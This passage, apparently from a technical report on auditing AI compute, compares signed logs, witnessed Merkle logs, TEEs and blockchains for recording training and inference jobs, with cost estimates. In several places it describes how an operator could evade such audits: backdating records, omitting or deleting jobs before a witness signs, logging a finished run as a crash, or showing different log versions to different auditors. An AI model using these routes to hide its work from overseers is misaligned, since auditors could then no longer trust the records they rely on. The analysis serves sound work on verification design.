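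A trusted timestamp gives the latest time the record could have been created. Suppose the witness signs a root at 10:00 that doesn't cover the record, and one at 11:00 that does. The company could have written the record at 10:22 or 10:58. It could also have changed the recorded end time or compute use several times before 11:00, and the log would look the same.

According to Mih, a record can be backdated by up to the interval between roots plus the time the witness takes to respond. With hourly roots and a five-minute response, a record's timestamp could be up to 65 minutes too early without the record looking late.

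The two roots also don't show that the company wrote the record after 10:00, since it could have prepared the record days earlier and held it back. The company can rule this out by including a value in the record that nobody could have known before 10:00, such as the root the witness signed then. The auditor would then know that the company finished the record between 10:00 and 11:00, but not when the chips did the work.

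The order of entries is also weak evidence of the order in which jobs ran. Laurie and colleagues don't require entries to follow the order of their timestamps, so record 5 may describe an earlier job than record 4.

### Records lost by accident

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how many records a simple log lost when several writers added to it at once. The log was a text file with one record per line, part of a Python system that controls what AI agents may do, and all the tests ran on one Windows 11 computer. When records arrived one after another, the log captured every step. With simultaneous writers, records disappeared without any warning:

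| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 torn lines containing damaged records. The software skipped them when it read the file, so nobody would have noticed them without a separate check. Jing fixed the problem by letting only one writer use the file at a time, writing each record in a single operation and forcing it onto the disk before continuing. The log then lost nothing in five repetitions at each of four settings, from one writer to eight, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

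These percentages don't apply to a properly built log, where one process gives each record its position and stores it safely before issuing a receipt. The fault could still occur before records reach the log. If a hundred training servers write to a shared file and the company later uploads that file to a Merkle log, the tree will preserve only the records that survived in the file.

Well-designed logs also fail. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log:

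| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Log issued a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| Log added certificates later than promised | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Signed root was inconsistent | 4 | 4 |
| Data loss | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Stolen private key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer, who runs a service that monitors these logs, attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security breach. In 2016 a keeper reused a real log's key for a test log. In 2020 another keeper connected a test log to the production database, which ruined two logs. The most common problem was issuing receipts before adding the certificates to the log, which caused six failures and probably four more. Ayer recommends withholding the receipt until the keeper has signed and stored a root that covers the entry. He estimates that this, simpler storage, and software that guards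 against configuration mistakes would together have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

Logs also ran into problems as they grew. In *Yeti CT log database issue*, Rowley (2022) reported that a log's database had probably become unrecoverable while the certificate authority DigiCert was preparing to move it to larger machines. Three years later, another DigiCert log reached 1.25 billion entries, although the company had tested its software only up to a billion, according to a message quoted in *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Ayer, 2025).

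A one-bit error can make a log impossible to repair. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, rebuilt the tree and got a different root from the one the keeper had signed. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) traces the mismatch to a flipped bit in the hash of one entry, probably from a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The keeper couldn't repair the log because it would have needed either a certificate that matched the damaged hash, which is infeasible to find, or a second root for the same number of entries, which would have looked like fraud.

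The monitor would have raised the same alarm for a deliberate change as for this accident. The keeper then reported that one bit of the entry had changed, and Ayer confirmed this by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn until one version fitted the tree. An auditor of AI jobs would need a similar investigation before accusing an operator. The operator would also need a procedure for retiring a broken log, such as freezing it, keeping it readable and recording its last valid root at the start of a new one.

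Web users noticed nothing, because browsers require receipts from several logs for each certificate. An AI company could likewise submit each job record to two logs with different keepers. This protection weakens as logs are retired. Ayer (2022), in *Retiring several Google CT logs in Chrome on 01 May 2022*, explains that a website's 27-month certificate had stopped meeting browsers' rules because all four logs containing it had been retired. Auditors may need job records for longer than 27 months, so someone has to copy them from retired logs into working ones.

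Losing the data behind an entry is just as serious. Valsorda's directory logs only hashes of encryption keys, and he warns that losing an original key would look exactly like hiding a malicious one. An AI company should therefore store the originals safely before it submits their hashes. A witness can't help recover them because it has only roots.

Monitors have caught real misconduct too. In 2015 Google's monitor found a certificate for google.com that Google had not authorised. According to SSLMate, Symantec, a company that issued certificates, had created over 100 test certificates for 76 domains without their owners' permission, and after further misconduct all the major platforms stopped trusting it. Google could recognise the unauthorised certificate because it knew which ones it had ordered. But a hospital that reads a job log sees only a hash of a dataset, so it can't tell whether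 its patients' notes are in it.

### Sequence numbers and paired records

The tree's numbering covers only records that reach the log, so the operator can also number each job when it starts. If the log contains FT-0316 and FT-0318 but not FT-0317, the auditor can ask what happened to the missing job. This would also expose losses like those in Jing's test, provided each record gets its number before the software tries to write it.

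The operator can defeat the check by running the clinical job without a number, or by renumbering the later jobs before a witness signs. Both are harder if someone else assigns the numbers. For example, a cloud host could issue a number whenever it allocates chips, and the auditor could then compare the host's list with the log.

Pairing a record of each job's start with a record of its end reveals jobs that started but have no recorded result. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose this for a market in which strangers run AI models for each other. Before a job starts, the market's gateway signs a statement of the model, settings, price and deadline, along with a salted hash of the input. Afterwards, the worker and the gateway both sign a receipt that contains a hash of the output. Every accepted job must end in either a receipt or a record that it was aborted,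 and a missing receipt leads to an abort or a dispute. The worker wants to be paid, so they have a reason to complain if the gateway leaves out the receipt.

For the clinical job, the company would log the starting weights, dataset root and configuration at 09:00, and the final weights and compute after 10:21. If a witness signs a root at 10:00, the company can't later erase the job if it dislikes the result. It also can't claim afterwards that it used a different dataset without contradicting its first record. A start record with no matching end after, say, a day would prompt an inquiry. This works best for long jobs, because a three-second query will normally start and finish between two roots, so the operator could delete both records before the witness sees either.

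The company could also let the job finish, keep the weights and log it as a crash. Some crashes are normal, so the auditor can't treat every aborted job as suspicious. But if the log records a crash after five minutes and the host's billing data shows that the job's chips ran for another 76 minutes, the company has to explain what the chips were doing.

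## What logging costs in time, storage and staff

An operator that logs its jobs has to hash the data, build and sign the records, store the records and the original data, and pay people to run and review the log. If the rules require TEEs, its jobs also run more slowly. Hashing and signing cost very little, even for the largest jobs. Slower jobs, storage for the original data, and staff cost far more, and which of these costs most depends on the operator.

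### Hashing speeds

Benchmarks often give the number of clock ticks, or cycles, that a processor core needs to hash one byte. Dividing the core's clock speed by this number gives its speed in bytes per second. eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) gives cycles for a 2023 Intel laptop processor, and a post on Python's bug tracker gives speeds for a ThinkPad laptop. Both used a single core:

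| Hash function | Cycles per byte (eBASH) | Resulting speed at 3.7 GHz | Speed on the ThinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 2.05 | 1.8 GB/s | 1.8 GB/s |
| BLAKE3 | 1.72 | 2.2 GB/s | 2.1 to 8.8 GB/s |
| SHA3-256 | 6.46 | 0.6 GB/s | No figure |

BLAKE3's speed on the ThinkPad depended on which processor instructions the software used. BLAKE3 splits data into pieces that a core can hash side by side, so it benefits from instructions that handle many numbers at once, whereas SHA-256 has to finish one block before it starts the next. BLAKE3 loses this advantage on short messages. At 576 bytes, eBASH measured 3.45 cycles per byte for BLAKE3 and 2.33 for SHA-256. A company could therefore use BLAKE3 for large checkpoints and SHA-256 for short job records.

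### Hashing a six-week training run

The model in the compute-threshold example has 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 4 bytes per token, its dataset takes up 60 TB. One core running SHA-256 at the ThinkPad's speed would hash the dataset in about 9.2 hours, and BLAKE3 at its fastest would take 1.9 hours. The training run takes about six weeks on 5,000 H100s, or five million chip-hours.

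Hashing before the run means reading all 60 TB from storage an extra time. The training software can avoid this by hashing each batch when it loads. Over six weeks, the data loads at an average of 17 MB per second, less than 1% of what one core can hash. The extra read is still necessary if an auditor wants a root for the whole dataset before training starts.

The company also has to hash its checkpoints. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 200 GB, which one core hashes in 110 seconds. If the company saves a checkpoint every hour for six weeks, hashing all 1,008 of them takes 31 core-hours, over three times as long as hashing the dataset.

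A badly designed system could waste far more than that. If all 5,000 chips sit idle for 110 seconds every hour while one core hashes the weights, the company loses 3% of the run, or about 150,000 chip-hours. The company can instead hash in the background or have each server hash its own share of the weights. With eight chips per server, 625 servers would each hash 320 MB in under 0.2 seconds, and a Merkle tree would combine the hashes.

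### Building and signing records

Ed25519 is a widely used signature scheme with 64-byte signatures. SUPERCOP's *Test results for amd64, hertz, crypto_sign/ed25519* (2026) gives 220,796 cycles for its test on an AMD Zen 4 core, or about 58 microseconds at 3.8 GHz. The figure doesn't separate signing from verification, so it shows only the order of magnitude.

Kao timed how long it takes to create complete fixed-size records, using a signature scheme based on the same type of mathematical curve. On one thread of a 3 GHz server processor, a prototype took 28.4 microseconds to hash a record's fields and sign the result, or about 35,000 records per second. With 16 cores it produced 280,000 per second. That is only eight times the speed from 16 times as many cores, though Kao calls the scaling near-linear. Checking records in large batches took 6.1 microseconds per record on 16 threads and 2.5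 on a mid-range graphics chip.

Kao's events were synthetic, with random metadata, so these times don't include hashing large files or collecting information from a working AI system. A million records took a few gigabytes, or a few thousand bytes each. Twelve hashes and an Ed25519 signature need only 448 bytes, so most of each record must have been other data.

The software that Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues used on chat records was much slower, at about 147 microseconds per record without signing. The ThinkPad could hash an average exchange from their data, about 3,100 bytes, in under 2 microseconds. The computers differ, but the gap suggests that their software, written in Python, spent nearly all its time reading, arranging and writing data. It still took only 95 seconds to load, hash, chain and verify 539,258 records. Block size hardly affected speed. Assembling 139,258 records took 0.64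 seconds in blocks of 100 and 0.63 seconds in blocks of 5,000.

Signatures that resist quantum computers take up more space. ML-DSA-65, a standard post-quantum scheme, has signatures of 3,309 bytes, about 50 times as large as Ed25519's. SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, needs at least 7,856 bytes. Switching from Ed25519 to ML-DSA-65 would enlarge a signed record of twelve hashes from 448 bytes to about 3,700. Signing time is less of a concern. Even if each record took ten times as long as in Kao's test, one core could still sign about 3,500 per second.

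An operator with many small jobs can save time and storage by signing a Merkle root instead of each record. One ML-DSA-65 signature per minute adds up to 1.7 GB a year, however many records the roots cover.

### Storing a year of inference

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre of 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. They assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second all year and that each token leaves in its own message. Each message takes about 200 bytes, mostly formatting such as the model's name and the time.

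| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 100,000 × 2,000 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Tokens per year | 2 × 10^8 × 31.5 million seconds | 6.3 × 10^15 |
| Hashes, one per token | 6.3 × 10^15 × 32 bytes | 200 PB |
| Original messages | 6.3 × 10^15 × 200 bytes | 1,260 PB |
| Drives for the originals | 1,260 PB ÷ 28 TB × €500 | €22.5 million |

Computing the hashes takes relatively little hardware. The data centre's messages add up to 40 GB (320 gigabits) per second, which about 22 cores could hash at the ThinkPad's SHA-256 speed if the software grouped the messages into longer blocks. Cankaya and colleagues would use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They estimate that 13% of one $4,000 FPGA could hash 410 gigabits per second.

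With one hash for every 100 packets, the hashes shrink from 200 PB to 2 PB. At the same drive price, the auditor's storage cost would fall from €3.6 million to about €36,000, but the operator must still keep all 1,260 PB of originals.

The operator could save much more by storing only the tokens and rebuilding the formatting when the auditor asks. At 4 bytes per token, a year of answers would take up 25 PB, which would need about €450,000 worth of drives. The rebuilt messages have to match the originals byte for byte, so the operator must also keep any timestamp or identifier that it can't recompute.

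Cankaya and colleagues treat the storage needed for prompts as negligible. They argue that the answers' formatting would take up ten times as much space as the prompts, even if the prompts had 20 times as many tokens as the answers. But that is true only if each prompt token takes one byte. At 4 bytes per token, the prompts would add 80 bytes for every token of output, or about 500 PB a year. Chat services often resend the whole conversation with each new question, so the operator could remove many duplicates, but it can't ignore prompts when planning storage.

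The €22.5 million also covers only the drives, not the servers that hold them, the network, power, cooling, spare copies or replacements for failed drives. The 45,000 drives in the estimate would draw about 360 kilowatts if each used 8 watts. Keeping three copies would triple the price, and an agreement that required five years of records would multiply it by five again, to about €340 million. Cankaya and colleagues put their original figure at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, but keeping three copies for five years could raise that share to 15%.

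However, few data centres run at full speed all year, and a service can send several tokens per message, so an ordinary text service would need much less storage. At the sizes Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues recorded, a service that handled a billion exchanges a day would produce 1.1 PB of originals and 0.14 PB of hash-only records a year. One copy of each would fit on fewer than 50 drives, which would cost about €23,000. Images, video and long documents would add to this.

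### Slower chips inside a TEE

A TEE for AI work has to cover both the main processor and the AI chips, and the hardware encrypts the data that passes between them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the resulting slowdown by running the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 chips, the generation after the H100. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting a low figure. They cite a similar result from Nvidia, which also has an interest in a low figure.

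*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured the H100's throughput, the number of tokens it produced per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured how long users waited when requests arrived at a fixed rate.

| Source | Hardware | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, adjusted software | Under 1% |
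| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, standard software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | Inference, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Inference, same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Inference | 4–8% lower throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Inference, Mistral-7B | About 21% longer wait |
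| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Inference, Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 27–30% longer wait |

Much of the difference on the B200 comes from how often the main processor sends commands to the AI chip. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In their simulation, one step of text generation needed 181 commands and took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When the software recorded the whole sequence beforehand and launched it with a single command, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

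Larger batches also help, because the chip does more calculation for each command and transfer. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested an H200, reports that overhead is high for small batches and short inputs and falls as both grow. Chrapek and colleagues saw the same pattern on the H100.

Training is harder to speed up. The chips constantly exchange the results they need to update the weights, and in a TEE they have to encrypt that traffic. Asad and Grunseid attribute their entire 10–13% training slowdown to this encryption. They didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently, so a run on 5,000 chips could slow down more. They also left out the time needed to start the protected machine and produce an attestation, which matters little for a six-week run but could matter for a job that lasts a few seconds.

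Such measurements can easily go wrong. An earlier test had left the chip in an abnormal state, so one of the researchers' early runs showed a 16% slowdown for a workload whose true slowdown was 2%. They restarted the machine between later runs.

### Engineers and reviewers

Cankaya and colleagues expect the labour for a demonstration of their network device to cost more than the parts, but there are few published figures for staff costs. The estimates below are therefore rough, and they assume that a day of staff time costs €500.

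The clinical fine-tuning job described earlier is an example of a small laboratory's work. Its 100,000 notes take up about 200 MB as tokens, and each version of the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. One core can hash all of this in about 18 seconds. The chip time for the job costs about €3, at €2 an hour for an H100.

Suppose an engineer spends two weeks adding logging to the training script, setting up a signing device and testing that the laboratory can restore its originals, then spends a day each month replacing keys, updating software and investigating failed submissions. This comes to 22 days in the first year, or €11,000. A laboratory that ran 20 such jobs would pay €550 per job for logging, almost 200 times the cost of the chip time, while one that ran 2,000 would pay €5.50 per job. Small laboratories could share the fixed cost by using a cloud host that offers logging as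 a service, though they would have to trust the host with their records.

Software can check a million signed records in about six seconds at the speed Kao measured on 16 threads. People are needed for questions that can't be answered from a record's hashes. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each of 300 sampled training documents, for example to check their licences, would need 75 hours, at a cost of about €4,700.

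Interruptions to large training runs may need explaining. Cankaya and colleagues note that Meta reported 419 interruptions over 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If each one left an aborted job in the log and took 15 minutes to explain, the total would be about 105 hours. Recomputing parts of a job to check its results would also use chip time.

Searching through queries could require far more people. The classifier in the earlier virology example flagged about 10,100 of a million queries. Reading them at two minutes each would take 337 hours. A service with a billion queries a day would need about 42,000 full-time readers. To manage with fewer, it would have to raise the classifier's threshold, read only a sample, or search only when investigators had a specific reason.

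### The largest cost for each operator

The table compares these costs under a few more assumptions. A chip-hour costs €2 and a core-hour costs €0.05. The training company employs two engineers for six months to run the log, and the inference company employs ten people for a year. The storage cost is the price of drives for one copy of the originals, and the training company keeps only the weights from each hourly checkpoint. The slowdown figures come from Asad and Grunseid. The table leaves out recomputation and any fees for a distributed ledger.

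| Cost | Six-week training run, 5,000 chips | Year of inference, 100,000 chips | Small laboratory, 20 fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | €2 | €10,000 | Under €1 |
| Drives for originals | €5,000 | €22.5 million | €6 |
| Slowdown in a TEE | €1.0–1.3 million | €26–53 million | Up to €21 |
| Staff | €110,000 | €1.1 million | €11,000 |

For the training run, the TEE costs about ten times as much as everything else combined. Drives would remain a small expense even if the company kept everything it needed to resume from each checkpoint. A full checkpoint includes the running averages that guide weight updates and can take up 1.4 TB, seven times as much as the weights. Storing one every hour would raise spending on drives to about €26,500.

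For inference, using the TEE and storing the originals cost similar amounts, and which costs more depends on the rules and the software. Storing three copies of the originals would cost more than a 3% slowdown. But an operator that ran standard software at a 35% slowdown would lose over €600 million of chip time, far more than any plausible storage bill. If the operator already uses TEEs to protect its customers' data, logging adds little to the TEE cost, and storage becomes the main expense.

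A large operator can avoid the slowdown by capturing records with a network device at the edge of the data centre or, if the auditor trusts the operator to do it, in its own software. Using its own software would save it over a million euros on the training run. If it used a network device, it would still have to pay to store the original messages. Neither choice would change the small laboratory's bill much, because almost all of that bill pays for the engineer's time.

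## What a distributed ledger adds to an ordinary signed log

A distributed ledger replaces a log's single keeper with several parties, each of which stores a copy and helps decide what goes in it. Blockchains, the best-known kind, group records into blocks and include each block's hash in the next, much like the hash chains described earlier. They add a consensus protocol, a procedure by which the parties agree on the next block.

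If the protocol works, all honest parties hold the same records in the same order, and no party can rewrite them alone. The records also survive the loss of any one copy. The software alone doesn't guarantee any of this, because an AI company that runs all the servers can rewrite every copy. The European Data Protection Board (2026), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, notes that blockchains are generally assumed to have strong integrity and availability, but that in practice there may be no formal agreement on the level of service.

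The word "ledger" doesn't always mean a distributed one. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" for tracking how the public influences AI systems. The proposal assumes an append-only log with hashes and optional signatures, which one organisation could run.

### Full records on the ledger

In the most direct design, the company would put its whole job record on the ledger:

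1. The company signs the record and sends it as a transaction to one of the ledger's servers, called nodes.
2. The node checks the signature and format and passes the record to the others.
3. One node puts the waiting records into a block.
4. The other nodes check the block and accept or reject it under the consensus protocol.
5. Every node stores the accepted block, and the auditor can read any copy.

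A 2018 competition in genomic privacy tested something close to this. Entrants had to use a blockchain program called MultiChain to store logs of who had accessed genomic data at four sites. The rules required a separate transaction for each log entry and banned storage outside the ledger. *Efficient logging and querying for blockchain-based cross-site genomic dataset access audit* (Ma, Cao and Xiong, 2020) describes the entry that came third.

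The first version stored each entry seven times, once for each field an auditor might search. The improved version removed the duplicates and added an index of time periods, so a search over a long period didn't have to look up every timestamp in it. This reduced storage by 25% and made searches by date at least ten times faster, close to the speed of LevelDB, an ordinary database, but it made searches on a single field slower.

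The sample data had 100,000 entries per site, and the researchers simulated all four nodes on one desktop computer. Their tests therefore show that auditors can search a ledger reasonably quickly, but they don't show how the ledger performs when its nodes are far apart or dishonest. Ma and colleagues assumed that the ledger already had a working consensus protocol and enough capacity.

Capacity is a serious problem on public chains, which anyone can join. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that Bitcoin can process at most 3.3 to 7 transactions per second. An AI service with a billion queries a day receives about 11,600 per second. Even at 7 per second, Bitcoin would need four and a half years to record one day of those queries, and only if it processed no payments during that time.

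Fees also rule out recording every query on a public blockchain. In *A privacy-preserving, ethically governed blockchain–digital twin framework for auditable molecular comparison*, Shaikh, Sherwani and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of recording one comparison of biological materials on Ethereum. At the currency's July 2026 price, it would cost £0.52 when the network is quiet and £4.17 when it is busy, with a middle figure of £2.09. At the middle figure, recording a billion queries a day would cost about £2 billion a day. A developer could easily afford the fee for one record of a six-week training run, but the whole record would then be public and permanent.

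### A ledger run by named authorities

In a permissioned ledger, only approved organisations run nodes. For AI jobs, these could be several AI companies, a regulator, a cloud host and a university. They know each other, so they don't need the expensive protections that public chains use against anonymous participants.

Santin, Skarbovsky and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Verifiable and Auditable Federated Anomaly Detection*, designed such a ledger for federated learning, in which organisations train models on their own data and share only the results. Their example is a group of banks that want to detect fraud without showing each other their customers' transactions. The design uses Hyperledger Fabric, a common program for permissioned ledgers, and works as follows:

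1. A developer publishes the training program and records its hash on the ledger.
2. The ledger records which organisations will take part and which program they will use.
3. Each organisation downloads the program and checks it against the recorded hash.
4. Software creates a key pair for the job, puts the public key on the ledger and gives the private key to the running program.
5. The program trains on the organisation's data and signs its results. Code on the ledger checks the signature before storing them.

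The banks get a shared record of which version of the program each of them was supposed to run. But each bank controls the machine that holds the private key, so a dishonest bank might use the key to sign results from a different program, and the ledger would accept them. Santin and colleagues tested whether sharing improved fraud detection, using 20 simulated organisations and a public set of 284,807 card transactions. They didn't report the ledger's speed or cost.

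Permissioned ledgers can be much faster than Bitcoin. Shaikh and colleagues cite reported speeds of 3,500 to 20,000 transactions per second for Hyperledger Fabric, though they didn't test it themselves. The lower figure is less than a third of the billion-query service's average load, while the higher one would cover it. They calculate that their own design could handle at most 28 to 83 records per second, depending on how often the nodes add a block, but they didn't measure this either.

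Some companies already sell ledger-based records of AI work. EQTY Lab announced Verifiable Compute with Intel and Nvidia in December 2024. The company says the product creates signed records in protected hardware and registers them on Hedera, a public ledger whose nodes are run by a council of large organisations. These claims do not come from an independent test. Hedera can preserve the order of the records it receives, but it can't detect a forged attestation from a machine whose owner has extracted the chip's keys.

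### Anchoring a root on a public chain

Anchoring keeps the records in an ordinary log and puts only the log's root on a public chain. For the clinical fine-tuning job, it would work like this:

1. Every hour, the company computes the root of its log.
2. It sends a transaction containing the root from an address that it has registered with the auditor, and pays the fee.
3. The chain's participants add the transaction to a block.
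4. When the auditor asks about the clinical job, the company supplies the job record, its inclusion proof and the location of the transaction.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the root on the chain.

The root is 32 bytes long whether the log gained one record that hour or a billion, so Bitcoin's capacity is no longer an obstacle. At £2.09 per transaction, hourly anchoring would cost about £18,300 a year, or between £4,600 and £36,500 at the other two prices. These estimates are probably too high, because Shaikh and colleagues priced a longer record than a bare root. A thousand operators could combine their roots in a Merkle tree and anchor only the top value, which would cost each about £18 a year. Surety's newspaper notices serve the same purpose as an anchor, with printed copies in place of nodes.

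An anchor shows that the root existed by the time of the block, without relying on a timestamp from the company or the auditor. But the chain accepts any 32 bytes, so if the company deletes the clinical job and anchors the root of the shortened log, the chain's participants will record it. To discover the deletion, the auditor has to demand a consistency proof between successive anchored roots, whereas a witness checks consistency before it signs.

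The company could also anchor two versions of its log from two addresses and show one to the regulator and the other to the hospital. Both roots would be genuine entries on the chain. Registering a single address prevents this only if readers check every root sent from it.

### Who has to collude

The table compares five arrangements for the clinical job's record. It assumes that the auditor requires countersignatures from ten of fifteen witnesses, and that the permissioned ledger has fifteen authorities and a protocol that tolerates some dishonest ones. "Control of the chain" means holding a majority of the computing power in Bitcoin, or a large enough share of the coins that participants deposit as security in Ethereum. The costs exclude storage of the original data.

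| Arrangement | Alter a logged record | Omit a job from the start | Backdate a record | Fork the log (show two versions) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed database | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Almost nothing |
| Witnessed append-only log | Operator and at least five witnesses | Operator | Operator alone up to the interval between roots; beyond that, with ten witnesses | Operator and at least five witnesses | Running the witnesses, which store one root per log |
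| Log anchored every hour | Operator with control of the chain | Operator | Operator alone up to about an hour; beyond that, with control of the chain | Operator alone, unless readers check every root from one registered address | £4,600–36,500 a year |
| Permissioned ledger | Operator and at least five authorities | Operator | Operator alone until the next block; beyond that, with ten authorities | Operator and at least five authorities | Fifteen full nodes and their staff |
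| Full records on a public chain | Operator with control of the chain | Operator | Operator alone until the next block; beyond that, with control of the chain | Operator with control of the chain | £0.52–4.17 per record |

The entries for alteration in the witnessed and anchored logs apply only after a witness has signed the root or the chain has recorded it, and only if the auditor checks the proofs.

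The witnessed log and the permissioned ledger have the same thresholds because the same arithmetic applies to both. Protocols that tolerate dishonest authorities generally work if fewer than a third are dishonest, so with fifteen authorities they tolerate up to four. Each block needs ten signatures, so at least five authorities would have to sign both of two conflicting blocks, and the same is true of two conflicting roots in the witnessed log.

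The permissioned ledger costs more to run than witnesses do because every authority stores and checks all the records, whereas a witness stores only the latest root of each log. If each of the fifteen authorities spent one staff day a month on its node, at the €500 a day assumed for other logging work, the labour would cost €90,000 a year. Witnesses also need maintenance, but less of it.

The ledger protects submitters from a log keeper who refuses their records. Suppose a cloud host wants to log that it assigned 64 chips to a job for which the company reported only one chip. If the company keeps the log, it can refuse to add the host's record. On the permissioned ledger, ten of the fifteen authorities must sign a record, so at least six would have to refuse to block it. With ordinary logs, the host would need a second log that the company doesn't control.

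### One insider or two authorities

Shaikh and colleagues argue that their ledger protects against an insider who has the signing key. In a conventional signed log, they write, that insider can replace a record with a false one that looks valid. In their ledger, three randomly chosen authorities vote on each record, so an attacker would have to compromise at least two of them to get a false record accepted.

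This is a fair criticism of a signed database that nobody outside the company has copied or countersigned. It doesn't apply to a log with independent witnesses, where the insider would also need help from at least five dishonest witnesses to replace a record. Shaikh and colleagues compare their ledger with a signed log and two other ledgers, but not with a witnessed log.

Each ledger entry hashes all the fields of a comparison together, so it commits to everything about the comparison, including both materials, the similarity score and the settings. They also present this as an advantage, but the company's job record does the same without a ledger.

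The figure of two authorities also needs care, because it describes the approval of a false new record. Elsewhere in the paper, Shaikh and colleagues say that falsification requires a majority of all the authorities. Their calculations show how the risk grows as an attacker compromises more of them:

| Authorities in the pool | Compromised | Chance that at least two of the three voters are compromised |
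|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 4 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 8 | 34.4% |
| 200 | 80 | 35.1% |

With a 1.6% chance of success per vote, an attacker who could keep submitting false records would need about 63 attempts on average. The design limits how often each participant can submit, which would slow the attacker down. An earlier version of the paper reported a success chance below 7% when 40% of the authorities were compromised. That was the chance that all three voters were compromised, but the attack needs only two. The published version corrects this error.

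The prototype doesn't yet provide this protection. Shaikh and colleagues say its consensus software tolerates crashed nodes but not malicious ones, and they recommend a different protocol for real use. On a test network, they processed 3,000 records from a public chemistry database. The voters approved 1,236, rejected 1,588 and were still undecided on 176 when the paper was written. No hospitals or rival companies took part, so the test shows that the voting software runs but not that independent authorities would resist pressure.

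The voting has one advantage over witnesses, which check only that the log has grown properly. The voters recompute the similarity score and check for duplicates before they accept a record. A regulator could use such votes to keep out job records with missing fields or impossible compute totals. A log's keeper could run the same checks. An auditor could repeat them later, but a bad record might already be in the log by then.

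### A test for whether a blockchain is needed

Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais of ETH Zürich published a short test in 2018 for deciding whether a system needs a blockchain. Gerard (2018), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, lists its opening questions: whether the system needs to store data about its current state, whether it has several writers, and whether the parties can use a trusted third party that is always online. If the answer to either of the first two is no, or the answer to the third is yes, the parties don't need a blockchain. As DSHR's Blog (2018) explains, the test recommends an open chain like Bitcoin's only when there are several writers, some of them unknown, and no trusted third party. It recommends a permissioned ledger for known writers who distrust each other.

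A "writer" here is someone who helps extend the ledger. People who only submit or audit records count as readers. A log of one company's jobs needs only one writer, so a blockchain fails the test at the second question. A national log for many AI companies could also have a single writer, such as a regulator, if the companies trusted it to accept their records.

Gerard, a critic of blockchains, thinks Wüst and Gervais are too optimistic about them. A more specific problem for job logs is that Wüst and Gervais's questions treat the third party as either trusted or unavailable. A log with witnesses falls between those two cases, because readers can rely on it without trusting its keeper as long as enough witnesses are honest.

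### Two rival states

Suppose two rival states agree to log their large training runs but can't agree on an organisation to keep the log. The test would point to a permissioned ledger, because the two writers are known and don't trust each other.

However, each state could keep its own log and run a witness for the other's. If State A removed a training run after B's witness had signed a root that covered it, the witness would refuse to sign A's next root. B doesn't have to trust A or any third party, since it relies on its own witness.

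Consensus wouldn't give the two states much more than this. A protocol that works only if fewer than a third of its members are dishonest needs at least four members to tolerate one dishonest member, so with two members it tolerates none. A two-member ledger would also stop whenever either state refused to sign. To add two more members, the states would have to agree on neutral parties, and the original problem was that they couldn't.

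State B could also refuse to countersign a valid root and then accuse State A of tampering. A could respond by publishing the old and new roots and the consistency proof, which anyone can check without seeing the records. Anchoring each root on a public chain would also let A show other countries when it had committed to that root, even if B had refused to sign. Each state would have to be confident that the other couldn't control the chain.

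The states need consensus when their records can conflict. Suppose the agreement gives them a shared allowance of compute, and each has to claim part of it before starting a run. If both claim the last 10^25 operations at about the same time, they can't tell from two separate logs whose claim came first. They need a single order of claims, which could come from a shared ledger or from a record keeper they both accept. They could avoid the problem by giving each state its own allowance.

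### Unrecorded transactions

In *Cyberbiosecurity Implications for the Laboratory of the Future*, Reed and Dunaway (2019) make the stronger claim that blockchains eliminate the untraceable insider because nobody can execute an unrecorded transaction. They suggest using a blockchain to track dangerous pathogens, laboratory supplies and genetic sequences.

The claim is true of a Bitcoin payment because the payment is itself a change to the ledger. But a laboratory worker can pocket a vial without making an entry, and an AI company can start a training run without reporting it to any node. These events happen outside the ledger, so they are recorded only if someone reports them. That is why the operator can omit a job without anyone else's help under every arrangement in the collusion table.

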